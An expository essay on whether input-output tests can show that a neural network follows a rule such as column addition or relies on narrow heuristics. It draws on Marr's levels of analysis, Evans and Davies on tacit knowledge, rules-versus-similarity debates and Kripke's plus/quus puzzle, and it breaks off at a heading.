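# Whether behavioural tests can tell rule-following from heuristic mechanisms in neural networks

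## Marr's three levels and the terms of the dispute

Artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can add numbers, draw logical conclusions and solve puzzles. A network that gets such problems right may be applying a general rule, as a person does when adding two numbers column by column, or it may be combining many narrow shortcuts that each work for some of the problems. Researchers in AI and cognitive science disagree about which of the two happens inside networks, and about what evidence could settle the question. The evidence that is easiest to collect is a network's answers to test problems. Outsiders can get little else for many leading models because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out, the companies that build them don't release the weights or the training data.

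The dispute goes back to at least 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the day could not be models of the mind. They said these networks lacked a symmetry found in human thought, where anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, review the evidence that current networks have much of this ability. They conclude that if a network can behave this way without built-in symbols, the same behaviour in humans is weaker evidence that human minds operate on symbols.

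### Networks and behavioural tests

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each of which has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and turns the total into another number, its activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until inputs lead to the wanted outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. As Griffiths and colleagues note, this basic idea has not changed since the field began, though the largest networks now have trillions of weights. A language model is a network trained mainly to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol.

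The units are arranged in layers. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation behind each output token runs through a fixed number of layers, say 32. Easy and hard sums both get 32 rounds of computation per token, and the model gets more only by writing more tokens, for instance by showing its working before it answers. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the system raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose that after "36 + 59 =" the only logits high enough to matter are 12 for "95", 10 for "85" and 9 for "94". The probabilities of these tokens are then about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

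A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, defines its behavioural level in the same way, and adds that many different internal structures can produce the same input-output behaviour. Outputs here include graded ones, such as probabilities. A test that records only the top answer marks the model above as correct, while a test that records probabilities also picks up its lean towards 85, the answer column addition gives if the carry is dropped. Both tests are behavioural, but reading the activations of the middle layers, or changing them to see the effect, is not.

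### The cash register

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, introduced the vocabulary for separating what a system does from how it does it. He explained it using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982).

The computational level describes what the register does and why. The register adds, mapping a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. It adds because shopping requires four things: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, nor should splitting them into two piles, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr wrote that these four conditions define addition, which makes it the right operation, but a register that went back to 0 after 99 would also satisfy them, and would undercharge for any total above 99. The error does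 not undermine the idea of the level, but it shows how easily a list of sensible properties can fail to specify a single function.

The algorithmic level concerns how the register gets its result, which involves a representation for the numbers and a sequence of steps that works on that representation. A designer could choose ordinary decimal numerals and the school method, which starts with the rightmost digits and carries when a column comes to more than 9. Binary numerals would need different steps, and Roman numerals would make the work much harder. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that the fact that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers belongs to the computational level, while the numeral system belongs to the algorithmic level.

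The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A cash register full of transistors and a child with a pencil may use the same algorithm, although they have no parts in common. Marr also gave the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that played noughts and crosses using a standard unbeatable algorithm.

The dispute about networks depends on the levels being loosely coupled, not on there being exactly three. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many physical systems can run the same algorithm. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had earlier counted four levels, with one for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, compares Marr's scheme with similar ones by Pylyshyn, Allen Newell and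 John Anderson.

In a neural network, the weights and activations belong to the implementational level. The computational level is harder to specify, because a language model that adds is doing two things at once. Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, which is to predict the next token, and treat addition as relevant only where it helps with that. This approach helps predict errors. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in ordinary text. The levels can also be applied to part of what a system does. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) analyses a game-playing program and then the visual component inside it. For a question about how a network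 does sums, the relevant function maps pairs of numbers to answers. By the same approach, GPT-4's errors on the letter task show that it computed some function other than counting, although it was asked to count.

### Four ways to reach 95

Here are four ways a system could add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using 36 + 59 = 95 as the example.

Column addition starts on the right. In the ones column, 6 and 9 make 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95.

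A stored table has an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers. The system finds the entry for 36 and 59 and reads off 95 without doing any addition.

A third system combines two kinds of narrow cue, one for rough size and one for the last digit. If the first number is between 35 and 39 and the second is between 55 and 59, the sum must be between 90 and 98. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. Only 95 fits both cues. With the numbers divided into twenty bands of five, the system needs 400 cues about size and 100 about last digits. These 500 cues give the right answer for all 10,000 pairs, because each size cue leaves at most nine consecutive candidates, and no two of them share a last digit.

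The fourth way uses a circle with 200 evenly spaced marks, 1.8 degrees apart. The number 36 becomes a turn of 64.8 degrees and 59 a turn of 106.2 degrees. Together they make a turn of 171 degrees, which ends at mark 95. This method has a counterpart in real networks. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that language models often encode numbers by their position in repeating cycles, such as cycles of length 2, 5, 10 or 100.

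The four systems give the same answers for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They share a computational-level description but differ at the algorithmic level. Their answers differ on larger numbers. For 176 + 59, column addition gives 235, while the table has no entry. The cues still give a final digit of 5, but no size cue covers 176. The circle goes past its starting point and stops at 35.

### Rules and heuristics

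Rule-based and heuristic mechanisms both follow procedures, but the procedures differ in scope. The heuristic "if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5" is as exact an instruction as any step of column addition. A rule-based mechanism is one procedure with variables, applied in the same way to every input of the right form. A heuristic mechanism is one or more procedures tied to particular features or ranges of input, and it is reliable only where those features predict the right answer.

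By this standard, column addition is rule-based. So is the circle, because it treats every pair of numbers alike, although its rule is addition that wraps around to 0 at 200. The third system is heuristic even though it makes no errors on numbers from 0 to 99, so a heuristic system can be accurate. The table is an extreme case because it looks up every pair in the same way but stores the sums as 10,000 separate facts.

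The boundary between rules and heuristics is less clear than the definitions suggest. Column addition also needs a small table, the hundred sums of two single digits, which contains the same facts as the hundred last-digit cues, plus the carry. It is general because it reuses this table at every column and passes the carry along, so it works on numbers of any length. A real network could well fall in between, using a general procedure for part of the task and local heuristics for the rest.

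Researchers who look for heuristics in language models use the word in much the same sense. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sorts arithmetic units by whether they respond to a range of values, a remainder after division, a digit pattern or one exact value. These features can appear in one or both of the input numbers, or in the expected result. The scheme covers the size cues, last-digit cues and table entries described above.

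Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, use "heuristics" for cues that predict a model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. The model had to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The rule is to convert both to one unit and compare. Two simpler cues are which numeral is larger, which favours 110 cm, and which unit is larger, which favours 1.2 m. The researchers took a graded output, the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to the two answers, and tested what predicted it. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and metric lengths, the true difference in size (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 69 per cent of the variation over all pairs. That result alone might suggest that the model was following the rule with some noise. Among pairs of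 nearly equal size, however, the true difference accounted for only 2 per cent, while features built only from which answer each cue favoured accounted for 76 per cent. The two accounts differed mostly on these pairs, which a test on randomly chosen quantities would seldom include.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm over the same representations. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn applies these terms to theories of the mind. A theory is weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for their input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm they use. His usual example is a computer, which does arithmetic in binary, using operations that are not taught at school. The distinction is older than Pylyshyn's account,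 and Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) debated it as one made by Fodor.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a stricter definition. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states match. This means that each state in the first procedure has exactly one counterpart in the second, and that whenever state A leads to state B in the first, A's counterpart leads to B's counterpart in the second. Column addition and the circle are not strongly equivalent, because halfway through 36 + 59, column addition holds a 5 and a carried 1, and nothing on the circle corresponds to that state.

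How finely to distinguish algorithms is disputed. Buller discusses a computer that turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program for this computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and adds n. Another computes the same product and adds 2n − n. The philosopher Owen Flanagan had proposed accepting both as explanations of the computer's behaviour, since their outputs are always the same. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of how the machine reaches its output, and that at most one can be true. He is right, but the dispute over rules and heuristics does not depend on such small differences. Both programs are single procedures with a variable, and a test that could not distinguish them might still distinguish either one from a list of stored answers.

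### Two questions in one

"Can a behavioural test show that a network uses a rule?" runs together two questions with different difficulties.

One question is whether the outputs show which function the network computes. Any test uses finitely many inputs. Someone who tried Buller's computer only on 1 to 5 would have concluded that it copies its input, and someone who tried the circle only on small numbers would have taken it for ordinary addition. Bechtel and Shagrir raise the same difficulty when they ask how an observer could work out that a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols adds. Marr's answer was to look at the job the device does in its surroundings, but they think he was too optimistic about how often the surroundings make the function obvious.

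The other question is whether the function, once known, shows which algorithm computes it. A network fits a rule if it gives the outputs the rule prescribes, but it follows the rule only if something inside it embodies the rule and causes those outputs. Buller holds that behaviour could not decide between weakly equivalent algorithms, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, and that any evidence would have to bear indirectly on the states between input and output. Marr was more hopeful about behavioural experiments, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach the limits of their performance or lack critical information. The two positions are closer than they sound, because algorithms that fail on different inputs are not weakly equivalent. Marr's method works by finding inputs on which the algorithms' outputs differ. Whether such inputs exist,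 and whether a tester can find them, depends on the algorithms being compared.

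## What it takes to follow a rule rather than fit one

Searching for inputs on which two algorithms give different outputs makes sense only if there is a fact about which one a system uses. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether there is such a fact, mostly using grammar as their example. They differ on what following a rule requires beyond fitting it, and so on what evidence would show that a system follows one. Some of that evidence is behavioural.

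### Quine's schoolboys

The contrast between fitting a rule and following one comes from the philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that pick out exactly the same infinite set of strings as English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys' speech, since both describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because for Quine a grammar guides speech only if it helps cause it.

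For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, the only rules that guide native speakers of English are a few they remember from school. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something between fitting a rule and being guided by it. They held that native speakers have one particular grammar in mind, although they cannot state it, and that linguists should look for that grammar and not settle for any other that yields the right sentences.

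Quine asked what evidence could show which of two equivalent grammars a speaker follows. One grammar might build the string ABC from AB and C, and the other from A and BC. Speakers' judgements about which strings are sentences can't distinguish the two, because both grammars generate the same sentences. Asking speakers whether the real parts are AB and C doesn't help either, because neither they nor the linguists asking know what the question means.

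Despite this argument, Quine wanted more behavioural evidence. He wrote that any claim that a rule implicitly guides speakers has to connect with how they are disposed to behave in observable circumstances, and he suggested testing which transformations of a sentence, or inferences from it, they accept. For example, if AB is a unit for a speaker, she may be willing to move it to the front of the sentence as a block. Once a tester counts such judgements among the outputs, the two grammars may no longer be equivalent. King says that most philosophers think Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms, but argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

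In 1968, Jerry Fodor proposed a much more direct way to infer mechanism from behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* reconstructs his argument. Ruth can snap her fingers but cannot say how she does it. Fodor concluded that if the optimal machine simulation of her finger-snapping follows a series of instructions, then Ruth tacitly knows those instructions, because like effects have like causes. The example of the Danish schoolboys shows the problem with this argument. Someone could build one robot for each grammar, and both would talk like a native speaker, so Fodor's principle would support two incompatible conclusions about the speaker. To avoid this, only one robot could count as the "optimal" simulation, but the way the robots talk cannot rule either of them out.

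Quine's own requirement works badly for language models because they can recite the school method for addition whether or not it plays any part in how they add.

### One state for each word

The philosopher Gareth Evans defended the middle ground in 1981. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the usual argument that speakers know the rules of their language as follows. A rule explains what the speaker does by causing it, and it can be a cause only if the speaker knows it. Evans kept the causal claim but denied that speakers know the rules in the ordinary sense. He compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The person may avoid it, hide it from the children or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else she wants and believes, whereas the rat can only avoid it. A speaker's grasp of grammar is closer to the rat's state, because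 it only helps her speak and understand. Evans still called it tacit knowledge, but he meant a disposition, which he took to be an underlying state that causes the behaviour.

His example, which Wright (1986) examines in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, is a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa", for example, might mean that John is bald. One theory of the language, T1, has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another, T2, has 21 axioms, ten for the names (a refers to John), ten for the predicates (F is true of bald things) and one for combining them (a sentence is true if the predicate is true of the thing named). Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker who understands all 100 fits both.

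For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows T2 if she has 20 internal states, one for each word, that do the causal work. Two of the states are active whenever she understands a sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows T1 has 100 states, each responsible for one sentence. The two speakers should learn and forget in different ways:

| Event | Speaker with 100 separate states | Speaker with 20 shared states |
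|---|---|---|
| Learns ten sentences that together contain all 20 words | Understands those ten | Can understand all 100 |
| Loses one state | Loses one sentence | Loses the ten sentences with that word |
| Loses two states | Loses two sentences | Loses 20 sentences, or 19 if one state was for a name and the other for a predicate |

The prediction about learning assumes that the speaker can tell which part of a sentence's meaning comes from which word. The predictions about loss are very specific. If the 100 states failed independently and a speaker lost ten sentences, the chance of losing exactly the ten that share a word would be 20 divided by the number of ways to choose ten sentences from 100, or about 1 in 870 billion.

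But a list need not fail at random, and Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, gave a counterexample. In the version given by the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a speaker stores all 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. One kind reaches the cells row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to one row or column fails, the speaker loses all the sentences with one name or one predicate, as she would if she lost an axiom of T2, even though she only ever had a list. Davies's diagnosis was that the causal structure is not sensitive to the information in the cells.

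He therefore also looked at revision. Suppose the speaker learns that "a" refers to Mary, not John. If her knowledge has T2's structure, one change gives the ten sentences containing "a" their new meanings, but if she has the grid, she must rewrite ten cells.

Revision can also separate T2 from a third theory, T3, which has no separate axiom for combining words. Instead, each predicate axiom states how that predicate combines with a name ("F joined to any name is true if the thing named is bald"). T3 therefore has 20 axioms to T2's 21, which is presumably the difference meant in the title of Davies's 1987 paper, *Tacit knowledge and semantic theory: can a 5 % difference matter?* If joining a predicate to a name came to mean denying it of the thing named, a speaker with T2 would need to revise one axiom, while a speaker with T3 would need to revise ten.

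*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that someone could invent a nutrient story for revision too. Perhaps the grid has a mechanism that rewrites the rest of a row whenever one cell changes. But that mechanism would have to extract the name's new meaning from the changed cell and apply it to the other nine. A speaker with such a mechanism arguably has a single state that governs how she understands the name, so the objection is weaker than it looks.

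Wright agreed that data on learning and loss would be highly significant, but denied that they favour T2. They would fit T1 equally well if someone added that a single brain state helps to cause the understanding of every sentence containing a. He also noticed that Evans needs only 20 states for T2's 21 axioms, so no state corresponds to the axiom for combining words. Both points concern whether these states should be described in terms of meaning, which matters less for a network that adds. If one internal state explains every answer that depends on a carry, the network has the causal structure of the rule, however the state is described.

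Evans also expected a full account of the brain to settle which theory a speaker tacitly knows. Wright held the reverse, that patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the brain to accept. A similar point applies to artificial networks. Researchers can read every weight, but the weights are unlabelled, and nobody can identify a pattern of activation as "the carry" without finding out which outputs depend on it.

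Networks also pose a problem for Davies's version of the criterion, causal systematicity, which requires a common cause wherever a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern. Schröder objected in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) that this puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. In a distributed network, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. A table fails the criterion because every answer has its own cause, whereas a distributed network can fail it because nearly all its weights contribute to every answer and none are specific to the sentences about John.

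Grouping networks with lookup tables seems wrong, because a network may correctly interpret a new sentence and a table cannot. A network could therefore pass Evans's learning test and still fail Davies's causal one. Schröder proposed a modified criterion and suggested that implicit rules might be psychologically real without being causes. A less drastic option is to broaden what counts as one state. A pattern spread over thousands of units could qualify if changing only that pattern changed all the outputs that depend on the word.

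### Matching a new case to what is stored

Psychologists have had a similar argument about how people classify things. Someone who recognises a new animal as a dog might be applying a general rule or comparing the animal with dogs she remembers. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) defines the two processes by how the mind matches a new item to what it has stored.

An animal that is large, brown and furry, barks and has teeth can be classified by a rule or by comparison with remembered animals. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" requires a strict match, because the animal either meets the condition or doesn't. The rule is also more abstract than the description of the animal, as it ignores size, colour and teeth. In a comparison with remembered animals, the match can be partial, and the memories are as detailed as the description of the new animal. The difference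 in detail is relative, so a rule can be very specific as long as the items it applies to are even more specific.

A system can also have either strictness or abstraction without the other. A system that requires a strict match to fully detailed memories is just a memory bank, which recognises only what it has already stored. A system that allows a partial match to an abstract description corresponds to some prototype theories, in which a concept is a list of typical features and a new item belongs if it has enough of them.

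Under these definitions, the table of 10,000 sums described earlier is a memory bank, but the 500 cues about size and last digits are rules. A cue such as "the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9" either holds or doesn't, and it ignores everything else about the numbers. Hahn and Chater's distinction therefore doesn't match the one between rule-based and heuristic mechanisms, because a heuristic can be a narrow rule. An adder that relied on similarity might instead find the closest sum it remembered, say 36 + 60, and answer 96.

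Some psychologists doubt that the two processes are really distinct, since each seems able to imitate the other. Given any rule, we can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the rule gives them the same output and 1 if it doesn't. By this measure, 36 + 59 and 1 + 94 are perfectly similar, and a system that treats similar inputs alike will reproduce the rule. Hahn and Chater reply that this doesn't measure similarity, which depends on common properties, comes in degrees and is greatest for identical things. The measure has no degrees and treats two sums as perfectly similar even if they share only their answer. Hahn and Chater set aside the philosopher Saul Kripke's deeper scepticism about rules because they think it threatens the whole of cognitive science.

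Hahn and Chater also discuss more realistic cases of imitation, which are harder to dismiss. In one, taken from the psychologists Allen and Brooks, a creature is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. One system could store that condition and check it. Another could store a prototype with all three features and accept any creature that shares at least two of them. A third could be a one-layer network that adds 1 for each feature and answers "builder" when the total reaches 2. All three systems accept the same four of the eight possible combinations of features. Hahn and Chater say that the first uses a rule, the second uses similarity, and the third uses neither.

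Hahn and Chater exclude the network because it has no representation of a rule or an instance to match the input against. If no such representation were required, they argue, any regular behaviour would count as following rules. Newton's laws describe the orbits of the planets, but the planets do not represent those laws, whereas a motorist stops at a red light partly because she knows the traffic regulations. Networks trained by back-propagation, the standard way of adjusting weights, do not store their past inputs, and their weights transform the input without being compared with it. They also hold that a program wired to conclude B from "A" and "if A then B" is not following that rule of inference unless it also represents the rule.

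Hahn and Chater's definition seems too strict for a dispute about mechanisms. A cash register with the carrying procedure built into its wiring differs in the way that matters from one that looks up 10,000 stored sums, but Hahn and Chater would not call either a rule-follower. Their definition also makes testing pointless for the networks they discuss, since a network's design alone determines whether it follows rules.

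It is less clear whether this decides the answer for transformers, which arrived almost twenty years later. Griffiths and colleagues point out that transformers can use information at one position in a text to direct attention to another, much as a computer looks up an address in memory. To do this, the network compares a list of numbers computed from the current token with lists computed from earlier tokens, and draws more heavily on the tokens whose lists match better. This is at least close to a graded comparison with stored items, so worked examples in a prompt could serve as remembered instances.

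Hahn and Chater accept that rules and similarity can produce identical classifications. They expect the two to differ in how a system learns, how easily it can be modified and how it behaves under noise. Evans and Davies, working in the philosophy of language, proposed much the same kinds of evidence.

### Sharp and graded generalisation

A gradual decline in responses indicates similarity, because a strict match produces all-or-nothing answers. But a sharp boundary doesn't show that a system is following a rule, since similarity can also produce all-or-nothing answers, for instance when a system copies the label of the single closest item it remembers.

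The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum raised a more basic difficulty in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000). He argued that both patterns are special cases of Bayesian generalisation, in which a learner weighs every set the examples might come from. In a small version of his number game, someone chooses a set of numbers between 1 and 100 and shows us random members of it. Suppose there are only three candidates, all equally likely at the start: the six powers of two from 2 to 64, the 50 even numbers, and the ten numbers from 11 to 20.

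The example we see is 16. A random draw produces 16 with probability 1/6 from the powers of two, 1/50 from the even numbers and 1/10 from the numbers between 11 and 20. Dividing each of these by their total gives the three sets probabilities of 58, 7 and 35 per cent. The chance that another number belongs to the chosen set is the sum of the probabilities of the candidate sets that contain it. This is 65 per cent for 64, 42 per cent for 18, 35 per cent for 17 and 7 per cent for 40. These probabilities are graded, like judgements of similarity.

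Suppose we also see 8, 2 and 64. These rule out the numbers from 11 to 20, and the four draws together favour the powers of two over the even numbers by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The chance that 32 is in the set rises to almost 100 per cent, while the chance that 18 is falls to 0.02 per cent. The responses now look like those of someone applying a rule, although the calculation has not changed. A shift from graded to sharp answers is therefore poor evidence that a learner has switched mechanisms.

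Tenenbaum's account describes the conclusions that the examples support, but it doesn't settle which mechanism the learner has. A person or a network might reach roughly those conclusions without representing the candidate sets. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish psychologists' use of Bayes' rule to describe the best solution to a problem from their use of it as a hypothesis about the steps people go through.

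The psychologist Emmanuel Pothos tried to unite the two processes at the level of mechanism. *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005) proposed that a rule is a similarity comparison that uses only one or a few of an object's properties, so that rules and overall similarity lie at opposite ends of a continuum. Ulrike Hahn and Chater's earlier definition gives a reason to resist this. Ignoring most properties makes a comparison more abstract, but it doesn't make it strict. A system that compares only barking and fur can still treat a silent furry animal as half a match, while the rule about dogs doesn't apply to it. Pothos's continuum describes differences in abstraction well but leaves out strictness, which the definition also requires.

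### The level at which rules compete

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "the system uses a rule" as one claim, when it can be about any of several levels. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant it to be about the algorithm. For them, thoughts have parts, and mental processes operate on those parts, which accounts for the symmetry between "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents their challenge to neural networks as a dilemma. Either networks cannot explain this symmetry, and are inadequate as a theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, and are no alternative to the symbolic theory. On this view, a network that follows rules belongs to the implementational level, like the transistors in a cash register.

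Griffiths and colleagues propose moving symbolic systems such as grammar and logic up to the computational level, and neural networks up to the algorithmic level, where they approximate those systems. A speaker's sentences would then follow the grammar closely even though her mind uses no grammar to produce them.

Networks now produce much of the behaviour that once seemed to need symbols. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shares. People also fall short of the symbolic ideal. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. On some tasks that involve combining rules, small networks trained on a long series of similar learning problems match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models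 do. Networks show this symbol-like behaviour only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. On this argument, the symbolic system helps to explain the behaviour because the network learned to approximate it.

The last reason could also support the opposite conclusion, because a network trained on the products of a symbolic system might have learned an internal version of that system. Griffiths and colleagues leave this open. They think the truth is probably somewhere between networks that simply implement symbols and networks that have nothing like them, and that settling the question will require a better understanding of when one system implements another.

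A further difficulty in applying their proposal to the networks themselves is that "neural network" doesn't name an algorithm. Someone could build a network for each of the four ways of adding, from column addition to the circle. Placing networks at the algorithmic level implies that symbols need not be present at that level, but it doesn't determine which of the four algorithms a given network has learned.

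The philosopher Christopher Peacocke's "level 1.5" fits this question better. *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986) places it between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. It specifies the information a system draws on but not the steps in which the system uses it. Column addition draws on 100 sums of single digits and the convention for carrying, and whether the system adds the carry before or after the two digits makes no difference at this level. The stored table draws on 10,000 separate sums. For numbers up to 99, column addition and the table match at the computational level but differ at level 1.5. T1 and T2 differ in the same way. When people ask whether a network has learned a rule, much of what they want to know is at this level, because they care whether the answers come from a few general facts or thousands of particular ones, not about the order of the steps.

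The psychologist Bradley Love would specify the steps a system carries out as well as the function it computes. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015), he argued that models at the algorithmic level deserve priority because researchers can check them against both behaviour and measurements of the brain. An account that specifies only the function gives a neuroscientist nothing to look for in the brain. The argument is stronger for artificial networks, because researchers can record their activations completely.

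It assumes, however, that there is an algorithm to find. The cash register's designer decided what it should compute, then chose a method, then chose the parts. Nobody chooses the method when training a network. The arithmetic that the units perform layer by layer is always a correct description of the network's steps, but it is the same for every network of the same design, whatever the network has learned to do, so it can't separate rules from heuristics. A more informative description may hold only roughly, or only for some inputs. Griffiths and colleagues mention a circuit that helps a language model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Small changes in the syntax break the circuit, although its components are often highly modular. A network like this has some algorithmic structure, but less than a designed machine.

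What a behavioural test can show depends on the level of the claim being tested. If "this network uses the rule for addition" is a claim about the computational level, the network's answers are direct evidence, though nobody can check them all. At this level, a network can use the rule and also consist of heuristics, as the system with 500 cues does for numbers up to 99. If the claim is about the algorithm, correct answers to sums in that range cannot distinguish column addition from the cues. To tell them apart, the tester needs larger numbers, errors, or some sign of how much work each problem takes.

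Davies's revision test becomes useful at level 1.5. We can apply it by changing one stored fact in each addition system. If column addition treats 6 above 9 as 14 instead of 15, it gets 199 of the 10,000 sums wrong. That is 100 sums with those digits in the ones column plus 100 with them in the tens column, minus one because 66 + 99 is counted twice. If the heuristic system's cue for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 gives 4 instead of 5, the system gets 100 sums wrong. Changing the table's entry for 36 + 59 makes only that sum wrong. The circle stores no sums, so it has no such fact to change.

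To edit a network this way, a tester must first look inside it to find where it stores the fact. From outside, a tester can instead train the network a little further on "36 + 59 = 94" and see which other answers change. This test compares only inputs and outputs from before and after the extra training, but the results depend on the training procedure as well as on the network. A network with a perfectly general method might learn the false sum as a single exception, and a network full of separate shortcuts might change its answers to many unrelated sums because they all depend on the same weights.

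## Proofs and arguments about what input-output data leave open

We can learn about a network's mechanism from its outputs, for example by training it on one false sum and seeing which other answers change. Several well-known arguments set limits on what we can learn this way. Some concern inferring a function from a finite list of answers, and others concern inferring an algorithm from a function. The arguments rest on different premises, and some are much weaker for real systems, which have limited memory.

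### Plus and quus

In 1982, Saul Kripke drew a puzzle about addition from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the version given by *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 meets the sum 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant quus:

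x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition, and fits a huge number of other functions equally well. Of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, 3,249 contain only numbers below 57. If someone has checked only those, and the answer to each of the other 6,751 could be any whole number from 0 to 198, the number of functions that fit the data has about 15,500 digits.

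The natural reply is that the person meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. The sceptic asks what makes this a disposition to add. Her dispositions are finite, since she couldn't take in a number with a trillion digits, so they also fit many functions. They include mistakes too. Someone who tends to forget the carry is disposed to answer 85 to 36 + 59, and we would normally say that she adds badly, not that she performs some other operation perfectly. What she means by "plus" is supposed to determine the answer she ought to give, even when she is disposed to give a different one.

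Kripke's own solution was that an answer counts as correct if it still stands after a community's corrections. *Rethinking Evaluation* argues that people and language models differ here, because other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test is compared only with a fixed set of past judgements. This contrast holds once training has ended, but it is weaker during training, which consists largely of correcting the network's outputs.

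### Doubts about meaning and doubts about prediction

Kripke's puzzle differs from the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone with Hume's doubt accepts that there is a fact about how a network will answer 68 + 57, and doubts only that its earlier answers reveal it. Giving the network that sum would settle the doubt about it. Kripke's sceptic grants that we know every answer a person has given or would give, and still asks what makes some of them mistakes.

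For networks, most of the practical worry is Hume's problem of induction. Once training has fixed the weights, a network computes a definite function from texts to probabilities, whether or not anyone knows which. Within a fixed range, we can learn a lot about that function by random sampling. Quus and addition differ on 6,751 of the 10,000 pairs, so a tester who tried ten random pairs would miss the difference only about once in 76,000 attempts. A network that gets 300 random sums right very probably errs on less than 1 per cent of the range, since one with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. But this reasoning applies only to the range the tester sampled. A version of quus that departs from addition at one million would pass every test on smaller numbers.

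*Rethinking Evaluation* conflates Kripke's doubt with Hume's when it treats a collapse in accuracy on longer sums as something the quus puzzle predicts. Kripke's argument does not predict this, because it applies equally to someone who adds flawlessly. The paper's experiments test whether models keep to a rule as problems grow, so they are evidence about Hume's question.

A smaller version of Kripke's question matters for networks. If a network answers 85 to 36 + 59, its weights determine that the output is 85, but they don't determine that this is a mistake. The network may be adding but have hit a performance limit, meaning a limit of memory, precision or attention that makes a system misapply a rule it has. Or it may be computing a different function correctly. To prefer the first description, we need some reason to think the network adds at all, such as an internal structure that adds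 correctly in most cases and fails in identifiable conditions.

### Block's look-up table

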